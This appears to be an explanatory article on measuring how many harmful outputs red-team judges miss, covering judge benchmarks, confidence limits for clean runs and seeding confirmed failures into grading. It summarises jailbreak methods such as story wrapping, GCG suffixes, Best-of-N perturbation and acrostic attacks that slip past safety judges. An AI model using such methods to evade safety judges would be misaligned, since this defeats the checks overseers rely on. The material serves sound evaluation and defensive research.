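# Estimating judge recall by seeding known failures into red-team grading

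## Judge recall and clean red-team results

Red teaming means deliberately attacking an AI model to find inputs that make it produce harmful outputs. Developers do it before they release a model, and outside auditors and academics often do it afterwards. A campaign may try thousands of prompts, and its headline result is usually the share of attacks that worked, which is sometimes zero.

A red-team campaign may report zero harmful outputs because the model produced none or because the judge missed them. The judge is the part of the campaign that decides whether each output is harmful. It may be a list of search terms, a trained classifier, a language model or a person, and any of these can miss a harmful output. A judge's recall is the share of harmful outputs that it flags. Recall is hard to measure when results are clean, because the campaign has caught no failures to learn from.

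### How a red-team run works

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, describe a pipeline that several open-source testing tools share. The tool sends adversarial prompts to a target model, which is the model under test, and records the responses. A judge then gives each pair of prompt and response a label, 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. The average of the labels is the attack success rate:

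ASR = (1/N) × Σ E(xᵢ, M(xᵢ))

Here N is the number of attacks, xᵢ is a prompt, M(xᵢ) is the target model's response to it, and E is the judge. The rate depends on E, so changing the judge can change the rate even when every response stays the same.

Simple judges apply fixed rules, such as searching for refusal phrases like "I can't help with that". They are cheap to run and always give the same answer for the same text. Other judges are language models that grade the response against a written rubric. Red teams use both kinds because a large campaign produces more text than people can read. Usually, people then read the outputs that the judge flagged and confirm or reject each one.

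Some campaigns use additional models in place of those people. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with 7,826 harmful requests. A fast scorer graded responses while the attacks ran. Every apparent success went to a panel of five language models from different vendors, and an attempt counted as a jailbreak (a successful evasion of the model's safeguards) only if at least four agreed. The panel confirmed 3,217 of the 6,840 attempts it reviewed.

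Franco describes a procedure that sends only apparent successes to the panel, so about 142,000 of the campaign's roughly 149,000 attempts were judged by the first scorer alone. The survival rates do not measure how many successes that scorer missed. For one attack on Fable 5.1, the panel upheld 93.8% of the cases the first scorer had flagged. This suggests that few of its flags were false alarms, but a scorer that flagged only the most blatant successes could produce the same figure.

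A red-team result can depend heavily on the choice of judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models and graded the responses in three ways. One attack, DeepInception, wraps the harmful request in a science-fiction story. Across 150 combinations of request and model for this attack, a fine-tuned classifier found no successes, while a Qwen3 model that followed written scoring instructions found 56. A team that used only the classifier would have reported a clean result for DeepInception.

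The 56 may or may not have been real. On another attack, which translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, the classifier counted 94 successes and the other judge counted 4, and many of the responses had only translated the request back into English. Disagreement between judges does not show which one is wrong. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, determining that requires independent reference labels on individual responses, which in practice means human verdicts that the analyst treats as the truth.

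Those verdicts need a stated criterion. The same model has a higher failure rate if borderline answers count as harmful than if only usable instructions do. The true failure rate is therefore the share of the target model's outputs on the tested prompts that are harmful by the stated criterion.

### The four outcomes of grading

With a reference label for every output, grading has four possible outcomes.

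| | Judge flags the output | Judge calls the output safe |
|---|---|---|
| Output is harmful | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Output is harmless | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

The usual rates follow from these counts, and they are the ones that medicine uses for diagnostic tests, as set out in *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies*:

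- Recall = TP / (TP + FN). Medical papers call it sensitivity.
- False negative rate = FN / (TP + FN), or 1 minus recall.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN).
- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all outputs.

Recall is calculated over harmful outputs only, whereas accuracy is calculated over all outputs, nearly all of which are harmless when harm is rare. Suppose we compare three hypothetical judges on 10,000 outputs from a target model, 20 of which are harmful.

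| Judge | Harmful outputs flagged, of 20 | Harmless outputs flagged, of 9,980 | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 99.80% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 10 | 10 | 99.80% | 50% | 0.1% |
| C | 18 | 100 | 98.98% | 90% | 1.0% |

Judge A never flags anything, yet it is 99.8% accurate. Judge C catches nearly all the harm but has the lowest accuracy of the three, so anyone choosing a judge by accuracy would pick A or B.

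The share of outputs that a judge flags is no better as a guide. If p is the true failure rate, that share is on average

recall × p + false positive rate × (1 − p).

Judge C flags 118 outputs, or 1.18%, about six times the true rate of 0.2%. Judge B flags 20 outputs, which matches the true rate because its ten misses and ten false alarms cancel. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a judge's overall rate can match the reference rate in this way even when the judge and the reference disagree about individual responses.

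Human checking of flagged outputs corrects false positives but not missed failures. People who read Judge C's 118 flags would discard 100 and keep 18. Nobody reads the 9,882 outputs that Judge C passed, so the two harmful ones among them go undetected. Judge A flags nothing, so the campaign ends in a clean result (people confirmed no flagged output as harmful) even though the target model's true failure rate is 0.2%.

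Rates that low matter for a model with many users. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) argues that a "safe" model can produce harmful outputs rarely and still produce some at the scale of deployment, and it lists mistakes by model judges as a source of error in its own estimates. Nguyen and colleagues saw something similar on a small scale when they gave Llama 2 50 harmful requests with no attack wording. With one response per request, the Qwen3 judge found no successes. With 100 responses per request, it found at least one success for half of the requests. An informal manual reading put the figure at about 42%.

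### What zero failures would prove with a perfect judge

Assume for now that the judge makes no mistakes. Finding zero failures in n outputs then puts an upper bound on the failure rate, but the rate may still be above zero because a rare failure can be absent from a finite sample.

Let p be the true failure rate and let the n outputs be independent. Each output is harmless with probability 1 − p, so the probability that all n are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

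(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms of the first line gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, because some were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications for the new keyhole operations. The paper gives the rule for n above 30. At n = 30 the rule yields 10% and the exact formula 9.5%, and the difference shrinks quickly as n grows.

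Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact form for small drug trials and use it to find how many clean trials a given claim requires. If about 31% of patients on a cancer drug normally lose hearing, and seven patients in a row who also receive a protective treatment do not, then the rate with the treatment is below 31% at 90% confidence. Rarer harms need far more trials, since showing that a failure rate is below 0.1% at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 clean outputs, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000.

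*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety benchmarks. Zero harmful outputs from 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, gives an upper limit of 0.57% on the rate of harmful outputs, or about one in 174. Zero from 2,100 prompts gives 0.14%. Kaur argues that laboratories should publish such limits instead of just stating that they observed no harmful outputs. This seems right, since the limits are easy to calculate.

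The 95% confidence level means that any rate above the limit would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies below the limit, which would require a prior view of how likely different rates are. Rates well below the limit often produce clean runs. Kaur calculates that a model with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 has a 36.8% chance of completing 10,000 independent trials without a failure.

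The rule of three is the zero-event case of a more general tool, the exact binomial interval, or Clopper–Pearson interval after the statisticians who introduced it in 1934. Suppose x of n trials are failures. The one-sided upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p for which x or fewer failures would occur with probability 0.05:

Σ (from k = 0 to x) C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. When x = 0, only the first term remains, and the equation is again (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For other values of x, a computer solves it, usually through the beta distribution. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) gives the limit as the 0.95 quantile of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x. For example, one confirmed failure in 10,000 outputs gives an upper limit of about 0.047%.

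Reversing the same calculation gives a lower limit, which is the limit that matters for recall. If a judge flags all 30 outputs already known to be harmful, the 95% lower limit for its recall on outputs of that kind is 0.05^(1/30), or 90.5%.

The interval is called "exact" because it is calculated from the binomial distribution itself rather than from a bell-curve approximation. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) explains that the interval covers the true value at least as often as the stated confidence level, whatever that value is, but is wider than the best approximate intervals. The extra width is reasonable for a safety claim. Thulin also gives the two-sided version, which splits the 5% between the two ends and so replaces 0.05 in the formulas above with 0.025. With no failures, the two-sided upper limit is about 3.7/n. Reports should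 state which version they use.

All of this assumes independent trials, and red-team data often violate that assumption. Prompts built from one template tend to succeed or fail together, and so do repeated responses to one prompt. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of outputs in a cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. With ten outputs per cluster and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 10,000 outputs carry about as much information as 5,300 independent ones. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and prefers to model the clustering directly. Adaptive attacks are harder to handle, because each probe depends on the reply to the last. Kaur counts a hundred such probes from one person as a single trial.

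The upper limit on the failure rate also applies only to prompts like those in the test. If real users send different prompts, a clean run doesn't establish an upper limit on the failure rate they will encounter unless a further argument connects the two sets of prompts.

### A clean run of 10,000 outputs

In a hypothetical campaign, a developer collects 10,000 outputs from a target model, with prompts drawn independently so that the simple formulas apply. A judge grades every output, people check the ones it flags, and they confirm none as harmful. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/10,000, or 0.03%, on the rate of harmful outputs. The exact one-sided formula gives 0.02995%, and the two-sided version about 0.037%. The developer could report, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one output in 3,300 is harmful under the tested prompts.

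That report would be correct if the judge had perfect recall. The 0.03% limit assumes that the model produced no harmful outputs, but the campaign showed only that people confirmed none among the outputs the judge flagged. If the judge misses some harm, a true failure rate above 0.03% could easily have produced the same result, so the limit is too low. With Judge A, the campaign would have given the same limit for a model that fails 0.2% of the time.

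How much a red-team campaign undercounts harmful outputs depends on the judge's recall, and evaluators can gather evidence about that recall during the campaign in two ways. They can plant seeds, which are outputs already confirmed as harmful, in the grading stream (the sequence of outputs that passes through the judge and its surrounding software) and count how many the judge flags. They can also do a re-review, in which people grade a sample of the outputs that the judge called safe and count the harmful ones.

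## Judge recall on human-labelled test sets

The most common way to measure a judge's recall is to test it on human-labelled outputs. Researchers collect a fixed set of outputs from target models, people mark each one as harmful or harmless, and the judge then grades the same outputs without seeing the labels. Once the labels exist, the test takes little effort, and anyone can repeat it when a new judge comes out.

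The uncertainty in a recall estimate depends on how many harmful outputs the test set contains. If 50 outputs are harmful, a set of 1,000 gives no tighter an estimate than a set of 100.

### Differences between judges

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges on 596 outputs from the validation set of HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. Three annotators had labelled each output, and Gao used the majority verdict as the reference label. One judge was the classifier that HarmBench's developers trained for this task. The other three were general-purpose chat models that Gao prompted with a short rubric. In the table below, precision is the share of flagged outputs that are truly harmful.

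| Judge | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 83.5% | 90.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 64.8% | 81.0% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 17.4% | 94.0% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 5.9% | 88.9% | 57.1% |

Gao's figures imply that about 270 of the outputs were harmful. The HarmBench classifier missed about 7 of them, and Qwen2.5-3B missed about 254. By the exact one-sided formula, the 95% lower confidence limit for the classifier's recall on outputs of this kind is about 95%.

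Larger prompted language models have done much better than Gao's three, which were small, ran in a compressed 4-bit form, and followed a rubric that Gao had not tuned. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, with a written rubric, and one of the authors labelled 624 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge missed 3 of the 366 harmful ones, a recall of 99.2%. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents with long-term memory, used Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the judge. It flagged 175 of the 177 responses that a human annotator considered unsafe when the agents used their memory. It also flagged 112 that the annotator considered safe, but people who check the flags can discard false alarms.

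Test sets are good for comparing judges on identical outputs and for identifying judges that miss most failures. A team about to use Qwen2.5-3B with Gao's rubric could use a single free GPU, as Gao did, to find out that it misses nearly all failures.

The denominator of any published miss rate is worth checking, because it may include harmless responses. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false negative rate of 9.6% on 270 responses labelled by two experts, and describes this as missing one violation in ten. But that rate is 26 misses divided by all 270 responses, including the harmless ones. The paper's other figures imply about 195 harmful responses, so the judge missed about 13% of them.

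### One classifier on several test sets

A red team that applies a recall figure from a test set to its own campaign assumes that recall measured on one set of harmful outputs holds for another. Several groups have tested the HarmBench classifier on different outputs, so their results can be compared to see how well this assumption holds for that judge.

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested the classifier on 100 outputs from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, half of them harmful by majority vote of three annotators. A language model then rewrote every output in a different style while keeping its meaning. New human labels for the rewritten outputs matched the original labels at least 99% of the time. The classifier's recall was 88% on the original outputs and 64% on versions rewritten to read like a story.

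*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) examines responses from two small Llama models to GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. One author labelled all 1,040 responses, including those that every judge rated safe, and found 48 harmful ones. The HarmBench classifier missed 21 of these, including 5 of the 22 from Llama 2 and 16 of the 26 from Llama 3. Of the 16 missed from Llama 3, 14 were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews.

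| Test of the HarmBench classifier | Harmful outputs | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench validation set (Gao) | about 270 | 97% |
| JailbreakBench sample (Eiras and colleagues) | 50 | 88% |
| The same sample, rewritten as stories (Eiras and colleagues) | 50 | 64% |
| GCG attack on Llama 2 (Wan and colleagues) | 22 | 77% |
| GCG attack on Llama 3 (Wan and colleagues) | 26 | 38% |

Most of these samples are small. With 50 harmful outputs, an observed recall of 88% has a 95% lower limit of about 78%. Chance still can't explain a fall from 97% to 38%, but a difference in criteria may explain part of it. Wan and colleagues counted fake news as harmful if it could plausibly cause harm, whereas the classifier's instructions ask for an unambiguous instance of the requested behaviour. A red team using the broader criterion would still count these outputs as missed failures.

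Rankings changed between test sets too. The HarmBench classifier had the highest recall of Gao's four judges, but it came seventh of the eight that Wan and colleagues tried. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, missed 3 of the 48 harmful responses in their set. GPT-4o missed between 7 and 16, depending on which of four sets of instructions it was given. A plain search for refusal phrases missed 7 but raised 27 false alarms. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35, and 23 of those were responses to misinformation requests, which the tool does not cover.

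Developers often report high agreement with human raters when they release a judge. Gao's result suggests that the HarmBench classifier's high figure was accurate for the original data, since those 596 outputs come from the set assembled to validate it. The later tests show that the figure does not generalize well to other outputs. Even the JailbreakBench results may overstate some judges' performance, because developers who released judges after that dataset may have trained on it or on similar data, as Eiras and colleagues point out. Eiras and colleagues, like Gao, also found that someone trying to mislead a judge can often make it miss harmful outputs.

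### Recall by attack type

WildGuard, another open safety classifier, had the highest recall in the JailbreakBench test, at 98%. It had the lowest, at 23%, when Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on Chinese text in *Who Judges the Judges?*. They wrote 538 risky queries, disguised them with 21 kinds of adversarial rewriting, and collected 35,508 responses from four target models. About 7,000 of the responses were harmful. The best judge, YuFeng-XGuard, flagged 63.5% of them.

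Recall was far lower on two attacks that use acrostics, in which the first characters of successive lines or phrases spell out the harmful content. When the target model had to write the acrostic, no judge flagged more than 14% of the harmful responses. When it had to extract a hidden answer from one, the highest recall was 26%. These two attacks also worked best, producing harmful responses about 70% and 91% of the time.

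A single recall figure for a whole test set therefore depends on its mix of attacks:

overall recall = Σ wₖ × recallₖ

Here wₖ is the share of the harmful outputs that came from attack k. In the Chinese benchmark, the two acrostic attacks account for about a quarter of the harmful responses to disguised queries. Without them, YuFeng-XGuard's recall would rise from 63.5% to at least 77%. A red team with a different mix of attacks should combine the recall for each attack using its own weights. It has to guess those weights, because it doesn't know which attacks produced the failures it missed.

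Recall alone can also make a judge look better than it is. PolyGuard, one of the seven, had a recall of 43%, close to Llama Guard 4's, but it also flagged 69% of the safe responses. On three role-playing attacks it flagged nearly every safe response, so its high recall there came from flagging almost everything.

### Labels supplied by models

The labels in the Chinese benchmark are only partly human. Three language models graded each response, and when they agreed, Yang and colleagues accepted the verdict and had experts inspect a random 20% of such cases. A fourth model reviewed the cases where the three disagreed, and experts inspected 40% or 80% of those, depending on how much the models disagreed. This made it practical to label 37,660 responses. However, if all three models missed the same harmful response, it would usually be labelled safe in the reference set. A judge that also missed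 it would be marked correct, and its measured recall would be too high.

Erez and colleagues relied even more heavily on a model's labels. They ran Garak, an open-source testing tool, against three target models and graded about 23,000 responses twice, once with Garak's default judges, which are mostly fixed rules, and once with Grok 4.1 using a general rubric. The two verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses for 22 of the 25 attack types, and on more than half of responses for six. The choice of judge could raise or lower a reported attack success rate by up to 33 percentage points.

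To find out which verdicts were better, Erez and colleagues had GPT-5.2 grade the responses for those 22 attack types. Grok's verdicts matched GPT-5.2's 89% of the time and the default judges' verdicts 72%, though the default judges did better on four of the attack types. One author then labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. GPT-5.2 raised 10 false alarms and missed 4 successful attacks.

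These figures say little about recall, because they measure accuracy, which can be high even for a judge that misses every successful attack.

### The Coin Flip audit

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) tested how well judges perform when the attack, target model and topic change. They used 100 HarmBench requests to run five attacks on four open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The simplest attack repeated the request. The most intensive, Best-of-N, made small random changes to the request's characters and tried again, up to 10,000 times.

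People scored the outputs from 1 (an outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. An output could count as harmful even if its instructions would not have worked. The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves and paid outside labellers to do another 4,272. The outside labellers first had to pass a ten-item quiz. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the assignments, they agreed with the outside labellers on harmful versus harmless in 95% of cases. The two batches add up to 6,642, the total in the abstract, although the paper gives 6,442 at one point.

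The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier. For the main comparison, they balanced the data so that every combination of attack and target model had equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs. This left 2,746 outputs, on which random guessing would score 50%.

Average accuracy across the judges was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a figure caption. It varied with each of the three factors:

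- **Attack.** On outputs from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge gave a harmful output a higher score than a harmless one 64% of the time for GCG. For a version of GCG that uses a judge's verdicts to guide its search, the figure was 48%. Moving the judge's threshold would not fix this, because its scores barely separate the two groups.
- **Target model.** The HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate on Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58% accurate on those of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Outputs from smaller models were slightly harder to judge on average.
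- **Topic.** Accuracy differed between HarmBench's harm categories and between individual requests. On the 41 easiest requests, average accuracy was 70%.

Using several judges together did not solve the problem. On some requests the judges were nearly unanimous and usually wrong.

These results are strong evidence that a judge's performance depends on what it grades, but they do not show how much harm the judges missed. On a balanced set, a judge that flags everything has perfect recall and one that flags nothing has zero recall, but both have 50% accuracy.

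The sample was also unusually hard. Another judge, StrongREJECT, had graded every output first, and people labelled only the outputs it flagged, so every harmless output in the sample was one that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged. The sample contained none of the plain refusals that make up most of a campaign, so the four judges would probably have scored much better on a whole campaign.

### Why labels on flagged outputs cannot give recall

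Schwinn and colleagues restricted the labelling because of its cost. Most attack attempts end in a refusal, and labelling those would have used up the budget and revealed few disagreements between the judge and the human labellers. The choice was reasonable for a study of false alarms.

The paper describes 1,437 of the labelled outputs as harmful (78%) and 5,205 as harmless (22%). The percentages appear to be swapped, because 1,437 of 6,642 is 22%. The paper also reports that the number of outputs falls as the score rises from 1 to 5. If it falls at every step, scores 3 to 5 contain at most three-fifths of the outputs, which rules out 78% harmful. So nearly four in five of the StrongREJECT flags in this sample were false alarms.

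The labels give StrongREJECT's true positives (1,437) and false positives (5,205). Calculating recall also requires the number of false negatives, which are among the outputs nobody labelled. Suppose the run had produced 100,000 outputs and StrongREJECT had flagged only these 6,642. Its recall would depend on how many of the other 93,358 were harmful.

| Harmful share of unflagged outputs | Harmful outputs missed | StrongREJECT's recall |
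|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93 | 94% |
| 1% | 934 | 61% |
| 5% | 4,668 | 24% |

The human labels fit all three rows equally well.

The same gap affects the four judges that graded the sample afterwards. Let s be StrongREJECT's recall, a be another judge's recall on the harmful outputs that StrongREJECT flagged, and b be its recall on the ones that StrongREJECT missed. The other judge's recall over the whole run is then

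s × a + (1 − s) × b.

Human labels can give an estimate of the judge's recall on failures the labellers caught, but not of its recall on failures they missed, or of the share they caught. If the judge and the labellers tend to miss the same outputs, the judge's recall is lower on the failures the labellers missed. For example, suppose the labellers catch 60% of failures, and the judge catches 80% of those and 30% of the rest. The judge's overall recall is then 60%, but the estimate from the labelled sample would be 80%.

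The design doesn't help when the first judge flags nothing, because people then have nothing to label. To estimate recall, people have to read at least some of the outputs that the judge passed, and correct for any they didn't read. Wan and colleagues avoided the correction by reading every response, which meant labelling about 22 for each harmful one. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, they would have had to label about 1,000 for each failure.

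### Changing the rubric

Recall measured under one definition of harm may not hold under another, even on the same outputs. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges altered safety definitions. One definition counted any mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe, even a neutral question about where to find resources on self-harm. On a multilingual set of 779 items, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts, but they changed about 5% on average. Accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points.

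The judges did just as well on the original definition when the researchers left it out of the instructions. This suggests that they were mostly applying a sense of harm acquired in training. It may also help explain the high agreement figures on standard benchmarks, whose definitions of harm tend to resemble those that developers train on. The experiments mainly used user requests, but the researchers report a consistent pattern for model responses.

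A stricter rubric is more worrying for recall. Suppose a judge flags 90 of 100 harmful outputs, and a new rubric adds 100 borderline outputs to the harmful class. If the judge flags a third of the additions, its recall drops from 90% to about 62%, even though it still flags the same 90 of the original outputs.

Even rewording the same rubric can change how many responses a judge flags. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of the instructions for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with the same definition of harm. On identical responses from DeepSeek V3, the share flagged ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. If the true rate was 37.5%, the version that flagged least had a recall of at most about 35%, but if it was 13.3%, the version that flagged most was raising many false alarms. Zhang had no human labels, so could not tell which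 was true. Much of the variation came from requests for copyrighted text, where the flagged share varied by about 40 percentage points, compared with less than 6 in every other category.

The cutoff matters too when a judge gives scores instead of verdicts. One of the GPT-4o judges in Wan and colleagues' paper rated harm from 1 to 5. With a cutoff of 3, it caught 32 of the 48 harmful responses. When only a 5 counted as harmful, as in some published work, it flagged about 14 responses, so its recall could not have exceeded 30%. A team that changes the cutoff or the wording can rerun the judge on the same labelled outputs, but if it changes the definition of harm, people have to relabel the outputs first.

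## Seeding confirmed failures into the grading stream

Seeding measures a judge's recall during the red-team campaign, whereas a labelled test set usually tests the judge in isolation, on outputs from someone else's campaign. Seeds go through the same software as the live outputs, and the evaluator can choose them to match the attacks in use.

### The procedure

1. Write down the criterion for harm, and list the strata that matter, such as attack types or harm categories.
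2. Collect candidate seeds and have people confirm each one against the criterion, without seeing any verdict from the judge.
3. Match the seeds to the live run. Each needs a prompt and a response with the same layout, language and typical length as the live outputs, and an attack type that the campaign uses.
4. Remove anything that identifies a seed, such as its file name, date or source. Keep the list of seeds in a separate file, and fix that list before grading starts.
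5. Insert the seeds at random positions throughout the run.
6. Grade everything with the same settings, and save the judge's raw reply as well as the final verdict.
7. Take the seeds out before calculating the attack success rate, then count the catches in each stratum.

The second step matters most because if the judge helped to find the seeds, they will be failures of the kind it flags, and its measured recall will be too high. The Coin Flip audit had the same limitation, since people labelled only what one judge had flagged.

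Small clues can undo the fourth step. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached labels to answers before six models judged them. Some labels named an expert, an ordinary person or a language model as the author, and others called the answer new or old. Both kinds shifted the verdicts, but the judges' explanations almost never mentioned them. Software can leak clues too. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted flaws in prediction models and asked GPT-6 Astra to find them. Before the first run, they noticed that error messages from Astra's tool exposed the code that added the flaws. They fixed the tool and afterwards read every call Astra had made to it.

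Calculating recall requires saving the raw replies. *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (2026) examines a project that had planted 69 errors in 47 synthetic care reports. The project's records held the final annotations but no independent output from the error detector, so there was no way to tell how many of the planted errors the detector had caught.

The seventh step is more complicated when people check the judge's flags, because a reviewer may dismiss a seed that the judge flagged correctly. A real failure dismissed this way would also be missing from the campaign's results. It is therefore worth counting both the seeds that the judge flagged and the seeds that reviewers then confirmed. Reviewers should not know which flagged outputs are seeds.

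### Where seeds come from

Earlier campaigns are the obvious source of failures from real target models, but they mostly supply failures that a judge caught. Failures that users reported, or that people found by reading every output, make better seeds because no judge selected them. Old failures also come from old attacks, and the judge's developer may have trained it on any that are public.

Experts can write harmful outputs of kinds that no campaign has yet produced, but these examples may be too blatant. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 570 synthetic failures that MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses to check its judges. The team designed each one as an unambiguous violation and dropped the borderline cases. A judge that catches all of them may still miss subtler failures.

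A model without safeguards can easily produce harmful outputs from the live run's attack prompts. However, it tends to comply fully, whereas a safeguarded model that fails may give a partial answer surrounded by warnings. People also have to confirm that each output is harmful, because setting up a failure does not guarantee one. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) altered the source passages that three models used to answer questions, so that a faithful answer would be false. Only about half of the answers plainly repeated the planted falsehood, and in most of the other cases the model refused to answer or left the falsehood out.

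Kaur recommends a related check called a positive control, in which the red team runs its whole attack procedure against a reference model known to be capable of the harmful behaviour. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such models but almost never report the procedure's success rate on them. A positive control tests the attack and the judge together, so a low success rate could be due to either.

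The last option is to edit real outputs, for example by inserting harmful instructions into a harmless response from the live run. This gives the closest match in format. But an edit may change the tone, making the seed easier to spot. The evaluator also chooses the size of the edit, which largely determines how hard it is to find. GPT-6 Astra missed only one of Liu and Yang's planted flaws, which was the smallest of its type.

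Using two or more sources of seeds shows whether measured recall depends on the source. If it does, the lowest figure is the safest to use. Agreement between sources is reassuring, but seeds from every source could still differ from natural failures.

### Seeding people and seeding models

Seeding a human grader's queue tests attention and expectation as well as judgement. Someone who has read 2,000 refusals in a row may skim the next output, or may doubt that it is harmful because nothing else has been. Seeds scattered through the run can reveal these lapses, which a short test beforehand would probably miss. Seeds also change the grading conditions slightly, because they make harm more common and because graders who know about them may read more carefully. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites older research in which people rated items relative to the range they had seen and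 avoided long runs of the same decision.

A language model that grades each output in a fresh prompt doesn't get tired and has no information about the previous 2,000 outputs. Given the same text and settings, it is as likely to flag a seed in a separate test as in the live stream. Live seeding therefore reveals little more about the model than a separate test does, but it also tests the software around the model, which can lose a harmful output in several ways.

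If the software shortens long responses to save money, harm near the end never reaches the judge. Some outputs may also bypass the judge entirely. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) audits a system in which fixed rules settled the clearer cases and only 264 of 550 responses (48%) went to the language-model judge. A recall figure for that judge alone would cover fewer than half of the system's verdicts.

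Errors can also arise when a program converts the judge's reply into a verdict. A program that searches the reply for the word "safe" will find it inside "unsafe". *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by searching for "unsafe" first, with three further methods for replies that the search could not settle. The red-teaming system described in *ACEA* (2026) substitutes default scores when it cannot parse the judge's reply. If such a default counts as safe, every unparseable reply about a harmful output becomes a false negative. The worst outputs could be the most affected, because a judge model may refuse to discuss them.

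*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) proposes an audit that first checks whether the evaluation software can return usable verdicts at all. Seeds can reveal faults that prevent this only if they enter at the beginning of the pipeline. Seeds added just before the judge's prompt skip the steps that might have lost them.

### Batches and the share of harmful outputs

To save money, some teams put many outputs in one prompt and ask for a verdict on each. The judge then no longer grades each output independently. Xie and Alanwar had five small open-weight models grade 2,000 social-media comments for harm, one at a time and in batches of 25. Shuffling the comments into different batches changed 13% to 16% of the decisions, whereas trivial changes, such as rewording the instructions, changed no more than 7%.

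Batching also changed how often some models flagged comments. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of the comments when it graded them one at a time and 31% in batches, and Granite's share fell from 59% to 43%. Both models ranked harmful comments above harmless ones about as well in batches, so batching seems to have raised their threshold for flagging, which would lower recall. Two of the other models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-4, flagged nearly the same share either way.

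*Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* (Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues, 2026) measured recall directly, though on a different task, screening research abstracts for a medical review. Four models screened 790 abstracts, 93 of which were relevant. GPT-5 mini found 99% of the relevant ones with 100 abstracts per prompt, 88% with 200 and 48% with 400. Gemini 2.5 Pro found at least 98% even with all 790 in one prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash had its lowest recall, 85%, with one abstract per prompt and reached 98% with 200. GPT-5 gave no usable reply with 400 abstracts per prompt. The effect of batch size varies so much between models that a team has to measure it for its own judge.

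The share of harmful outputs in a batch may also affect how the judge grades. Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, had models screen five collections of abstracts. In four of them, 3% to 17% of the abstracts were relevant, and grading in batches of 20 instead of one at a time raised the share that Llama 3.3 70B accepted by 4 to 11 percentage points. In the fifth, where 53% were relevant, batching lowered that share by 25 points. GPT-5 mini's share also fell in the fifth collection, by 11 points, but changed less consistently in the others. Hida and colleagues suggest that a model may tend towards accepting a middling share of each batch. This is plausible, but the collections covered different topics and only one was balanced.

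If harm judges behave like this, packing seeds into a few batches would push measured recall below its level at the natural failure rate. When a judge grades one output at a time, the share of failures can affect its decisions only if the prompt states it. Hida and colleagues also tested stating the share, which changed at most 2.3% of Llama's single-item decisions and 6.3% of GPT-5 mini's.

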